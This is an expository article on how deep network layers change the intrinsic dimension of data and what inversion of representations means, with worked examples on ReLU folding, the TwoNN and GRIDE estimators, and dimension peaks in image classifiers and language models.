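# Mapping deep networks by dimension and inversion: how layers transform data, and what can be recovered from them

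## Layers as maps, and what dimension and inversion mean

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that applies many simpler functions, called layers, in sequence. Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score for every category. A language model takes lists of numbers that represent pieces of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. If the layers are f₁, f₂, …, f_L, the network turns an input x into f_L(…f₂(f₁(x))…).

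A layer turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's *representation* at that layer. A list of 500 numbers is a point in a space with 500 axes, so a thousand images form a cloud of a thousand points. Each layer moves the cloud into a new space and changes its shape. Some researchers follow the cloud forwards and measure how many dimensions it fills at each layer, how cleanly its categories separate, and whether it has holes. Others work backwards, from a representation to the input that produced it, or from a network's outputs to its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Both groups want to know what information about an input survives through the network, and how.

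Christopher Olah described small networks this way in a 2014 blog post, *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*. His layers used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Such a layer stretches and squeezes space without cutting or folding it, as long as its linear step doesn't collapse any dimensions. Most networks since then use variants of the ReLU, a function that does fold space.

### A circle passes through one layer

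A ReLU layer computes ReLU(Ax + b) in two steps. The linear step multiplies the input x by a matrix A of weights and adds a fixed vector b. The ReLU then replaces every negative number in the result with zero.

Take as inputs the points of a circle of radius 1 around the origin of the plane, so that the point at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Let the linear step double the first coordinate, subtract 1 from it, and leave the second coordinate as it is. The circle becomes an ellipse, twice as wide as it is high, with its centre at (−1, 0). The ReLU then does something different to each of four arcs:

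| Angle of the input | Signs after the linear step | Position after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 60° | both positive | unchanged |
| 60° to 180° | first negative, second positive | on the vertical axis, at height sin θ |
| 180° to 300° | both negative | at the origin |
| 300° to 360° | first positive, second negative | on the horizontal axis |

The doubling is a stretch. The layer folds the second arc, where the height sin θ rises from 0.87 at 60° to 1 at 90° and then falls again, so the inputs at 70° and 110° both map to (0, 0.94). On the third arc, the layer collapses a third of the circle into a single point. The output is a closed loop with a short spike at the top.

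Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, work out the general case for layers with as many outputs as inputs and an invertible matrix A. With two inputs, such a layer divides the plane into four sectors. It changes one only linearly, flattens two onto half-axes and shrinks the last to a point. With d inputs, there are 2^d sectors of full dimension, and only one keeps that dimension. For ten inputs, that is one sector in 1,024. Real networks lose less than this count suggests, because many layers have more outputs than inputs and the data may not be spread evenly over the sectors.

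### Four numbers that go by the name of dimension

The studies of the forward direction report the "dimension" of a cloud of representations, but they use the word in at least four different ways. The curve (2 cos t, sin t, cos 2t) in three-dimensional space, with t running once from 0° to 360°, is enough to distinguish them. It looks like an ellipse from above, and it rises and dips twice as it goes around, like the rim of a saddle.

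Its *ambient dimension* is 3, the number of coordinates. For a layer this is simply the number of units, whatever the data look like.

*Linear dimension* is the number of straight directions that account for most of the variance. The eigenvalues of the points' covariance matrix give the variance along perpendicular directions called principal components. If t is equally likely to take any value, the eigenvalues for the saddle rim are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1. A common rule counts components until they account for 90% of the total variance. Here the first accounts for 67% and the first two for 83%, so the rule gives 3. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such cut-offs for use within small neighbourhoods of a dataset, and warns that the answer can depend heavily on the threshold.

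The participation ratio avoids a threshold. For eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

For 4, 1, 1 this gives 36/18 = 2. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe this ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio, but it raises the rank of the matrix, which is the strict count, by one. Small samples lower the ratio. For large samples whose points and units have similar overall size, Chun and colleagues find that the reciprocal of the measured ratio is on average about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of recorded units and γ the true value. A cloud with a true ratio of 50 would therefore measure about 25 in an experiment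 with 100 inputs and 100 units.

*Exact dimension* is the mathematician's notion, and it ignores bends altogether. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use the pointwise version. Write μ(B(x, r)) for the probability that a random data point falls in the ball of radius r around x. The dimension at x is then

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r shrinks to zero.

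If the probability in the ball behaves like r^d for small r, the quotient tends to d. On the saddle rim, halving a small radius halves the piece of curve inside the ball, so d is 1. For points that fill a solid body, halving the radius divides the probability by eight, so d is 3. Binnie and colleagues note that other definitions, such as the Hausdorff and box-counting dimensions, all agree with this one for smooth manifolds.

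A single layer can therefore change linear and exact dimension differently. For example, a layer that sends each number x between −1 and 1 to the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) bends a straight segment into a right angle. The dimension given by the 90% rule rises from 1 to 2 and the participation ratio from 1 to about 1.5, while the exact dimension stays at 1. In the circle example, the exact dimension falls because a third of the probability sits at the origin. Every ball around that point holds at least a third, so the quotient goes to zero as the ball shrinks.

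Researchers compute *estimated dimension* from a finite sample, so they can't take the limit in the formula, because once r is smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbour, the ball holds only one point. Estimators instead use distances between sampled points, most often from each point to its nearest few neighbours, and the result depends on the scale of those distances. Suppose that every point of the saddle rim has random jitter of about 0.01 in all three coordinates. With a very dense sample, an estimator that uses distances well below 0.01 returns about 3, because at that scale the jitter makes the rim resemble a solid. At distances around 0.1 it returns about 1, because the jitter is small enough that the rim resembles a line. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with a sheet of paper,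 which is three-dimensional at the scale of its molecules and two-dimensional at the scale of a drawing, even when crumpled. They also report that linear methods greatly overestimated the dimension of their image datasets, as one would expect if those datasets are curved.

Scale can greatly affect the estimated dimension. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model stores for each token (a word or word fragment). In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose embeddings have 768 coordinates, the median estimated dimension across tokens was 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones.

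Binnie and colleagues point out that a finite dataset has no dimension of its own, since a one-dimensional curve with enough bends can pass through every point. Only the distribution behind the data has a dimension, and inferring it from a sample requires assuming something about how tightly the underlying shape may bend.

### The manifold hypothesis

The usual assumption, called the manifold hypothesis, is that real data such as images and text lie on or near a manifold of far lower dimension than the space that holds them. A *manifold* is a smooth, possibly curved set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension near each of its points; the saddle rim is one-dimensional, and the surface of a ball is two-dimensional. In *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, Jones and Lanners (2026) point out that changing the background colour of a photograph yields another natural image, while changing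 its pixels at random yields noise, so only a few directions lead from one natural image to another. If the hypothesis is right, it would help explain why networks can learn from a feasible number of examples, since the number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Schulte and Rügamer note that many researchers credit part of deep learning's success to it, but that its validity is still disputed.

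Part of the dispute is about what the hypothesis claims. Jones and Lanners argue that it conflates two unrelated properties, being a manifold and having low dimension. Three lines that meet at a point, like the letter Y, are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold, because the junction does not look like a piece of a line. A sphere of dimension 999,999 in a space of dimension 1,000,000 is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. They think most real data have branches and regions of different dimension, so it is reasonable to assume the data are low-dimensional but wrong to call them a manifold. A milder revision puts each category of image on a separate manifold, perhaps with its own dimension.

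Another objection is that the hypothesis excludes almost nothing without further conditions. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, with any consistent distances between them, fits on some smooth closed two-dimensional surface with arbitrarily little distortion of those distances. This requires that the surface can have as many handles as needed and that its geometry can depend on the data. A real test therefore needs limits on the manifold's volume, on how much it bends and on how close its separate parts can come to each other.

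Robinson and colleagues tested whether token embeddings lie on a smooth, gently curved manifold in GPT-2 and three larger open models, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Around each token they counted how many others lie within radius r and plotted the count against r, both on logarithmic scales. The slope of that plot is a dimension, and on a gently curved manifold it should stay constant over small radii. They rejected the hypothesis wherever the slope changed by more than chance would allow, which happened at 33 to 68 tokens per model, or roughly one in a thousand. They concede that a manifold with very sharp curvature could produce the same result. The test leaves the other tokens undecided, because failing to reject the hypothesis doesn't show that it is true. It also covers only the fixed table of input embeddings, before any layer has acted on them.

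A distribution can have a dimension without lying on a manifold. The letter Y is not a manifold, because three arms meet at its junction, yet the pointwise formula gives 1 everywhere on it. Even at the junction, the probability within a small distance r is proportional to r. Measurements of dimension can therefore make sense even if the manifold hypothesis, read strictly, is false.

### Lipschitz, injective and invertible maps

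A map f is *Lipschitz* if, for some fixed number L, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is never more than L times the distance between x and y. The layer in the circle example is Lipschitz with L = 2, because its linear step at most doubles distances and the ReLU never increases them. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than the product of the individual constants. A Lipschitz map cannot raise exact dimension, and Schulte and Rügamer use this fact to argue against the usual reading of the dimension estimates.

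A map is *injective* if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. To be *invertible* in the strict sense, it must also reach every point of its output space, so that each output has exactly one input. Badger (2026) argues in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that language models are not strictly invertible, because they contain operations that are not injective, but that almost all of them are invertible on any finite dataset, because different inputs practically always get different outputs. Similarly, the circle layer is not injective on the whole circle, but it is injective on a dataset of three inputs at 30°, 150° and 330°, because their outputs differ. Anyone claiming that a network is or is not injective therefore needs to specify which inputs the claim covers.

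Badger adds a practical standard. He counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a realistic amount of computing, which he limits to about 96 hours on an Nvidia V100 chip. A function can meet the mathematical definition but not the practical one. For example, dividing every number by a billion is injective, but a computer that rounds the results to six decimal places can no longer tell most inputs apart.

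In *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, Xie (2026) studies how wide a ReLU layer must be to lose no information when its weights are random and normally distributed and it has no added vector b. For large layers, the probability of being injective on all inputs jumps from close to zero to close to one at a fixed ratio of outputs to inputs. Xie proves that this ratio lies between 4 and 7, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698. Recovering an input with n coordinates requires at least n active units, meaning units with an output above zero. A typical input activates half of the units, so two outputs per input coordinate would be roughly enough to recover it. But some inputs activate far fewer, and the layer has to be wide enough for the worst case. Carefully chosen weights can make a narrower layer injective. The map (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), which bent the segment into a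 right angle, needs only two outputs per input coordinate, and subtracting the second from the first gives x back. Trained weights are neither random nor arranged so neatly, so Xie's threshold does not determine whether any particular trained network is injective.

### What it can mean to run a network backwards

Researchers use "inversion" for several tasks with different starting points and goals. The least demanding is to find *one input* that produces a given representation. For someone who knows the circle layer and receives the output (0, 0.94), 110° is a correct answer even if the original input was at 70°. If the layer is injective on the inputs in question, a correct answer must be the original. Otherwise, identifying the original depends on outside knowledge that makes one candidate likelier than the other.

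A more demanding task is to describe *all inputs* that share a representation, a set called the preimage. Carlsson's *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) distinguishes three cases for a ReLU layer, and the circle layer shows all three if it accepts any point of the plane. Only the input (1, 0.5) produces the output (1, 0.5). No input produces (−1, 0.5), because a ReLU never returns a negative number. Every point whose first coordinate is at most ½ and whose second is at most 0 produces the origin. The layer no longer distinguishes between these points, and recovering only one of them would not reveal the rest.

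*Weight recovery* instead targets the network itself. The investigator chooses inputs, observes the outputs and tries to deduce the weights. If the circle layer's weights were hidden, the investigator could raise the first input coordinate from 0 to 1 and watch the first output, which stays at zero until the input reaches ½ and then climbs by 2 for each unit of input. The slope reveals the weight 2, and the position of the kink then reveals the added constant −1. In a deep network, the investigator sees only the final output and has to trace each kink back to the unit that caused it. Even perfect data can't determine the weights uniquely, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged.

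## Image classifiers: estimated dimension rises, then falls

In most image classifiers, the estimated dimension of the representations rises over the early layers and falls over the later ones. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found this pattern in fourteen networks from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, which date from 2012 to 2015. All are convolutional, meaning their layers apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Studies of newer models have largely kept the method.

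### The TwoNN estimator

The method rests on an estimator called TwoNN, for "two nearest neighbours". For each point in the sample, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to its second nearest. Suppose that the points lie on a d-dimensional manifold and that their density is roughly constant out to the distance r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so a smaller ball of radius r₂/μ holds a fraction μ^(−d) of the larger one. The ratio r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds a number μ with probability

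P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d), for μ ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto law with exponent d. It doesn't depend on the density of the points, so the estimator still works when samples are crowded in some regions and sparse in others. The median ratio falls from 2 on a line to 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface and both neighbours tend to be there.

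To estimate d from N observed ratios μ₁, …, μ_N, one looks for the value that makes them most probable. The law has density d·μ^(−d−1), so if the ratios are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability density is

N log d − (d + 1)(log μ₁ + … + log μ_N).

Its derivative with respect to d is zero at

d = N / (log μ₁ + … + log μ_N).

For the four ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02 and 1.20, the natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020 and 0.182. They add up to 0.346, so the estimated dimension is 4/0.346, or about 11.6. Four points are far too few in practice. The last ratio accounts for more than half of the sum, and without it the estimate would be 18.3. With N points, the typical chance error is about 1/√N of the estimate, which is 50% for four points and about 5% for 450.

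TwoNN is the simplest case of an older estimator that uses k neighbours. If T_i is the distance from a point to its i-th nearest neighbour, the k-neighbour maximum-likelihood estimate at that point is

d = (k − 1) / (log(T_k/T₁) + … + log(T_k/T_{k−1})).

With k = 2, the estimate at each point uses only one ratio, and the harmonic mean of these estimates over all points gives the TwoNN formula. A larger k makes the estimate at each point less noisy, but it also widens the neighbourhood, so curvature and changes in density have more influence. A third variant, Gride, compares the distances to a point's 2k-th and k-th neighbours, and reduces to TwoNN when k is 1.

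### Subsampling, and values above 20

Because an estimated dimension depends on scale, Ansuini and colleagues repeated their estimates on random subsets of the data. Removing points increases the distances between those that remain, so a smaller subset gives an estimate at a larger scale. If the estimate hardly changes, the data appear to have about the same dimension over that range of scales, and a single number describes them reasonably well.

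Subsampling does not reveal every error. Ansuini and colleagues report that TwoNN is close to the truth when the true dimension is below about 20, but underestimates higher dimensions when the sample is finite. They ask readers to treat any larger estimate as a lower bound. The error arises because the derivation assumes that points evenly fill the ball around each point, but near an edge of the data part of the ball is empty. The share of evenly spread points that lie within 1% of the shape's width from its boundary rises from about 4% in a square to about 64% in a 50-dimensional cube.

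The two-neighbour method underestimates high dimensions. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, tested it on 32,000 points spread evenly over cubes of known dimension. The estimate was 1.97 for a true dimension of 2, and 34 for a true dimension of 50. Schulte and Rügamer found that the shortfall keeps growing with the true dimension. The number of coordinates matters much less. Their estimates barely changed when they placed a 50-dimensional ball in spaces of different ambient dimension, and Ansuini and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy in a space with 100,000 coordinates. The width of a layer therefore does not distort the estimate by itself.

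### The profile in fourteen networks

Ansuini and colleagues began with a controlled dataset of 40 computer-generated objects, each in 36 views. They took a VGG-16 network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories, and retrained its last layers to recognise the 40 objects. The estimated dimension rose at the first pooling layer, which merges neighbouring units, and then fell. At the fourth pooling layer it was about 19, although that layer has roughly 100,000 units. The estimates were stable across a wide range of subsample sizes.

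The main experiment used AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five of ResNet, all pretrained and not retrained. The images came from the seven largest ImageNet categories, 500 from each. Five of the seven are dog breeds, so this is a narrow sample of what the networks can recognise. The researchers estimated the dimension of each category separately and averaged the seven results. To compare networks of different lengths, they used relative depth, which runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

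The estimated dimension peaked at about 100 to 120 in the VGG and ResNet networks, at relative depths of 0.2 to 0.4, and rose less in AlexNet. It then fell in every network, often to around ten at the output. Layer width does not explain this shape, because in VGG-16 the estimate kept rising after the number of units began to fall. The height of the peaks is much less certain than their position, because values above 100 are far beyond the range in which TwoNN is accurate and each was computed from only 450 images at a time.

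In VGG-16's last hidden layer, about 200 principal components were needed to capture 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated the dimension at about 18. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the representations lie on curved manifolds, which extend in many linear directions without filling the space those directions span. To check that TwoNN was not simply underestimating the dimension, they applied it to a random Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix as the real representations. The estimate for this cloud was far higher and kept growing with sample size. The real data therefore have structure that the covariance matrix does not capture. That structure could be curvature, but small separate clusters could have the same effect, because a point's nearest neighbours would come from its own cluster while the principal components would have to cover all the clusters together.

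### Random weights, shuffled labels and added brightness

Comparing a network before and after training shows whether the profile comes from training or from the architecture. In a VGG-16 with random weights, Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimated dimension was low and nearly constant across layers. Training raised the estimate in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. The 90% rule, by contrast, gave profiles of similar shape before and after training.

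In other untrained networks, the estimated dimension changes across the layers. Doimo saw it fall from 45 after the first convolution to 18 in an untrained ResNet-152, while Recanatesi and colleagues saw it rise almost continuously through another untrained ResNet. The baseline depends on the architecture and the data, so a trained network's profile is informative only when compared with the same network's untrained profile. In all three cases, though, after training, the estimate rose and then fell across the layers.

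Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after randomly shuffling the labels. The network memorised the shuffled labels perfectly, but what it learned could not generalise to new images. Its estimated dimension grew considerably in the second half of the layers and almost reached the maximum that the output layer's ten units allow. When the same network was trained on the correct labels, the estimate fell towards the output layer. The late fall therefore seems to require labels that follow a learnable rule.

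The early rise has a different cause. With ordinary MNIST images, the small network showed no rise. Ansuini and colleagues then brightened each image by a random amount, the same for all of its pixels, which reduced the input's estimated dimension from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% correctly, and its estimated dimension now rose before it fell. The added brightness had stretched the data so far in one direction that it largely determined which images were neighbours. Once the early layers reduced its influence, differences between the digits' shapes affected the distances again, and the estimate rose. The researchers suggest that contrast and lighting have the same effect in photographs.

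The experiment also shows how far an estimate can depart from the exact dimension. Adding an independent source of variation to the data can't lower their exact dimension, yet the estimate fell by about ten. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the rise in the estimate inside the network can't reflect a rise in the exact dimension either.

### Expansion, compression and the noise of training

Recanatesi and colleagues found the same two phases in 2019 with smaller networks. They trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They estimated dimension at two scales. The local estimator uses the distances between nearest neighbours. The global one links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measures distances along these links, and finds the sphere whose distances match best. Both estimates rose in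 the early layers of the trained networks and fell in the later ones, with values on the order of ten in layers of up to thousands of units.

ReLUs raised the estimated dimension by a factor of about 1.16 on average, while most of the compression came from the weight matrices.

To explain the compression, they point to the way networks learn. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Every batch is slightly different, so the adjustments are noisy. Suppose that a hidden representation h feeds one output through weights w, that the correct output is y, and that random noise of size σ disturbs each weight independently. The average squared error is then

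(y − w·h)² + σ²|h|².

The second term penalises long representations. If w is (1, 0), the output depends only on the first hidden unit. The representations (1, 0) and (1, 5) both give an output of 1, but the penalty is σ² for the first and 26σ² for the second. Because the second unit's activity adds to the penalty without changing the output, training under noise shrinks it. For a two-layer network without ReLUs, Recanatesi and colleagues show that the best solution removes every direction that doesn't affect the output. The early expansion fits this account too. A task that no flat boundary can solve in the input space needs extra directions, and training keeps them despite the penalty because they reduce the error.

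In a test, injecting extra noise into the weights of a seven-layer network during training made its representations more compressed. Smaller batches, which make the weight adjustments noisier, had a similar effect. These results support the mechanism, but the theory simplifies a good deal. It treats the noise as equal in all directions, which is not true of gradient descent. It also describes the removal of straight directions, while the experiments measured an estimated dimension that also depends on curvature and scale.

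### Larger samples, medical images and vision transformers

Doimo repeated the measurement on ResNet-152 with 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 categories, many more than in the original study. The peak appeared at layer 34 of about 150, a relative depth of 0.22. The hump formed within the first 13 of 90 passes through the training data, and the rest of training mostly lowered the estimate in the layers towards the output. The larger sample also showed that the estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, especially where the estimates were high, so no single number describes the peak. Laio supervised the thesis, so this was not a fully independent check. Schulte and Rügamer, who work elsewhere, followed the original procedure on AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks and found the same profiles.

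Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, varied the data instead. They trained six VGG and ResNet networks to distinguish two categories in each of eleven datasets, four of ordinary images and seven of medical scans, and used the k-neighbour estimator with k = 20. The estimated dimension peaked at an average relative depth of 0.57 for ordinary images and 0.35 for medical ones. They suggest that medical tasks rely on less abstract features, which a network can extract earlier. But the two groups overlap. The peak was at 0.40 for both ImageNet and three of the medical datasets. For the prostate scans it was at 0.05, so the estimate barely rose.

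Across the datasets, the height of the peak was roughly twice the estimated dimension of the raw images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89. For ImageNet the peak was 39, and in the original study it was 100 to 120. These heights are not comparable because the two studies differ in the estimator, the training and the choice of images.

Vision transformers, which have since become common alongside convolutional networks, cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Components called attention heads pass information between the patches. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) applied TwoNN to the outputs of individual heads in several such models, some of them trained without labels. The estimated dimension tended to rise in the first half of the model and fall towards the last layers. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes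 the same result in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent confirmation. Schulte and Rügamer measured whole layers in a standard vision transformer and in two models from DINOv3, a 2025 family from Meta, and also found a rise in the early layers.

The later part of the profile depends on what the network has learned to do. Image GPT is a transformer that OpenAI trained, without labels, to predict an image's pixels one after another. Doimo found that the estimated dimension peaks once in the small version and twice in the large one. At the output, the estimate returned to about its value at the input, as expected of a model that has to produce images rather than choose between categories. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) suggests that part of the difference between image transformers and convolutional classifiers comes from layer width,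 which is 512 in the small Image GPT and between about 10,000 and 1,000,000 in the convolutional networks.

In Image GPT, the layers in the dip also have the most useful representations for classifying images. However, the most useful layers do not always have low dimension. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) used vision transformers to classify sequences of measurements and got the best accuracy from middle layers at the first peak in dimension. The layer with the highest estimate was the same whether the calculation used all the samples or only an eighth of them, so in this case the peak's position was more robust than the estimate itself.

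### Last-layer dimension and test error

The most quoted result of the 2019 study is that networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer mistakes on new images. Ansuini and colleagues estimated this dimension in all fourteen networks, using samples of 2,000 training images from all ImageNet categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Their correlation with top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct category is not among the network's five best guesses, was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. Most of these estimates are in or near the range where TwoNN is reliable, so they are more trustworthy than the estimates at the peaks.

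Fourteen networks from three families can't show that compressing the data makes a network generalise, that is, perform well on images outside its training set. Networks within a family share most of their design, so they are not independent cases. The ResNets differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones have both a lower error and a lower dimension, so depth could be responsible for both. The influence could also run the other way. A network that has learned to ignore irrelevant differences between images of the same category will make fewer errors, and its representations will vary in fewer ways as a result.

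A better comparison keeps the architecture fixed. Ansuini and colleagues trained the same VGG-16 design 50 times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and found a correlation of −0.003 between last-layer dimension and accuracy. They plausibly attribute this to how little accuracy varied between runs, and conclude that the original correlation mostly reflects differences in architecture. Doimo compared 895 ImageNet categories, with 1,300 training images each, within a single trained ResNet-152. The estimated dimension ranged from 13 to 29 across categories, but had almost no relation to how accurately the network classified each one. This test used training images, so it does not measure generalisation directly.

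Shuffling the labels raises the dimension and makes generalisation impossible at the same time, so it also can't show that one causes the other. A direct test would raise or lower the dimension while keeping the architecture, data and labels the same, then measure the error on new images. The noise experiment by Recanatesi and colleagues comes close to this, but they report its effect on dimension and not on accuracy. When they doubled the width of their Fashion-MNIST network, accuracy rose by 2.1% while the dimension of its layers barely changed.

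## Language models: a peak of dimension in the middle layers

The estimated dimension also rises and then falls across the layers of many language models. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the peak in five models and examined what the representations there encode. They conclude that the peak marks the stage at which a model first works out the grammar and meaning of a text. An earlier study placed that stage after the peak, where the dimension is low again.

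### Five models and three collections of text

The five models are OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. All are transformers with 32 layers and between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters. For every token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. In these models the list has 4,096 numbers at every layer, so changes in width can't produce the dimension profile, though they might in a convolutional network.

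Cheng and colleagues took 50,000 sequences from each of three collections: Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText (Wikipedia text), and the Pile (web pages, code, books and research papers). Each sequence was 20 tokens long, or roughly 20 words, and could end mid-sentence. The researchers split each set of sequences into five groups of 10,000 and measured each group separately.

Each text contributes one point per layer, its *last-token representation*. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's representation can reflect the whole text. The model uses it to predict the next token. The researchers also tested two of the models on sequences of 128 tokens and got very similar results.

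### GRIDE and the search for a plateau

Noise can dominate TwoNN's estimate because it uses short distances. Cheng and colleagues therefore used GRIDE, the Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator, which compares the distance r_k from a point to its k-th neighbour with the distance r_2k to its 2k-th neighbour. If the points have constant density out to r_2k, the 2k − 1 nearer neighbours are spread evenly through a ball of that radius. The k-th neighbour is the middle one, so a ball that just reaches it typically has half the volume. The median ratio r_2k/r_k is therefore 2^(1/d), where d is the dimension. A median of 1.035, for example, implies a dimension of about 20.

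GRIDE uses all the observed ratios, not just their median. A ratio μ has the probability density

f(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k, k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1)),

where B(k, k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. As with TwoNN, the estimate is the most probable d, but for larger k a computer has to search for it. A larger k also makes each ratio more informative. The volume share of the smaller ball always averages one half, but its standard deviation falls from 0.29 for k = 1 to 0.06 for k = 32.

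The remaining choice is k, which sets the scale. To avoid noise at small scales and curvature at large ones, Cheng and colleagues doubled k repeatedly and looked for a plateau, a range over which the estimate hardly changes. They picked the plateau by eye and used the same k for every layer of a model on a given collection. For ordinary text, k was between 16 and 128, and was 32 in eight of the fifteen combinations.

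Halving or doubling k barely changed the profiles, but this check is limited because it covers only a narrow range of distances. In a space of 20 dimensions, a ball needs a radius only 7% larger to hold four times as many points.

### The peak, shuffled text and training

The estimates are in the tens, far below the 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, the peak starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models have a second peak near the output, which is lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two are equally high. The first peak starts at nearly the same layer on all three collections, although it is lower on the novels. It also appears in Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, and it is higher in larger models.

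To test whether the peak depends on meaningful text, Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each collection and cut the result into new sequences. This preserved word frequencies but removed grammar and meaning. The estimated dimension stayed low through all the layers. The models' response to ordinary language therefore contributes to the peak, but this comparison does not show which property of language matters. The variety of words in a text also affects the estimates.

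The peaked profile depends on training as well as architecture. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, published copies of the model saved at different points in its training. The estimates grew at every layer as training went on, and the profile became more peaked until the final copy at step 143,000.

### Information imbalance

Dimension alone doesn't reveal whether two layers arrange the same texts in similar ways. For this, Cheng and colleagues use *information imbalance*, which tests whether a point's nearest neighbour in one space is also close to it in another. Take N points that each have a position in both space A and space B. For every point, find its nearest neighbour in A, and then find that neighbour's rank in B, where rank 1 means nearest. The imbalance is

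Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B).

When there are many points, Δ is close to 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and close to 1 if neighbours in A are no closer in B than randomly chosen points.

For example, let A be the plane, with points a at (0, 0), b at (4, 0), c at (10, 0) and d at (1, 20). Let B keep only the first coordinate, so the points lie on a line at 0, 4, 10 and 1.

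| Point | Nearest in A | Its rank in B | Nearest in B | Its rank in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 2 | d | 3 |
| b | a | 2 | d | 3 |
| c | b | 1 | b | 1 |
| d | a | 1 | a | 1 |

The ranks in B average 1.5, so Δ(A → B) is 2/4 × 1.5 = 0.75. The ranks in A average 2, so Δ(B → A) is 1. The two values differ because B has lost the coordinate that separates d from the rest. Neighbours in the plane therefore reveal something about neighbours on the line, while neighbours on the line are no guide to the plane. (With only four points, the smallest possible value is 0.5. With 10,000 it is 0.0002.)

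In the language models, the imbalance from each layer to the first layer peaks at about the same depth as the dimension. Texts that are neighbours at the peak are often far apart in the first layer. The features that made texts similar at the input no longer determine distances there, though a layer could still encode the exact words in directions that contribute little to the distance between two points. A layer at the peak also predicts the neighbours in fewer of the layers after it than a layer on either side of the peak does.

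Information imbalance can also compare different models, since it uses only ranks. Cheng and colleagues found low values between models where their peaks overlap, so separately trained models arrange the same texts in similar ways there. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, which have the highest peaks, predict neighbours in the other models better than the reverse. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks are also similar. The researchers tried three other similarity measures, and the only one that gave interpretable results broadly agreed with these findings.

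### What the representations at the peak encode

To learn what each layer encodes, Cheng and colleagues trained *probes*, small networks that predict one property of a sentence from its representation. Two probes predict surface features, namely the sentence's length and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains. The other three require some information about grammar or meaning, because they detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, two clauses have been reversed, or a noun or verb has been replaced with a random one. The researchers dropped five other tasks because the results were either near the maximum in all layers or hard to interpret.

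Accuracy on sentence length begins to drop sharply at or just before the start of the peak. Accuracy on grammar and meaning approaches its maximum within the peak and then stays roughly level. In OPT, the peak and both changes come later, which makes it less likely that the changes simply happen at a fixed depth. As a control, the researchers trained probes on shuffled labels. These did no better than chance, so the probes weren't powerful enough to succeed by memorising arbitrary answers. Accuracy at identifying words often recovers after the peak, perhaps because the model has to predict a specific next word.

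The same pattern appeared in two practical tasks, recognising toxic comments and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Linear classifiers came close to their best accuracy within the peak and stayed near it in later layers.

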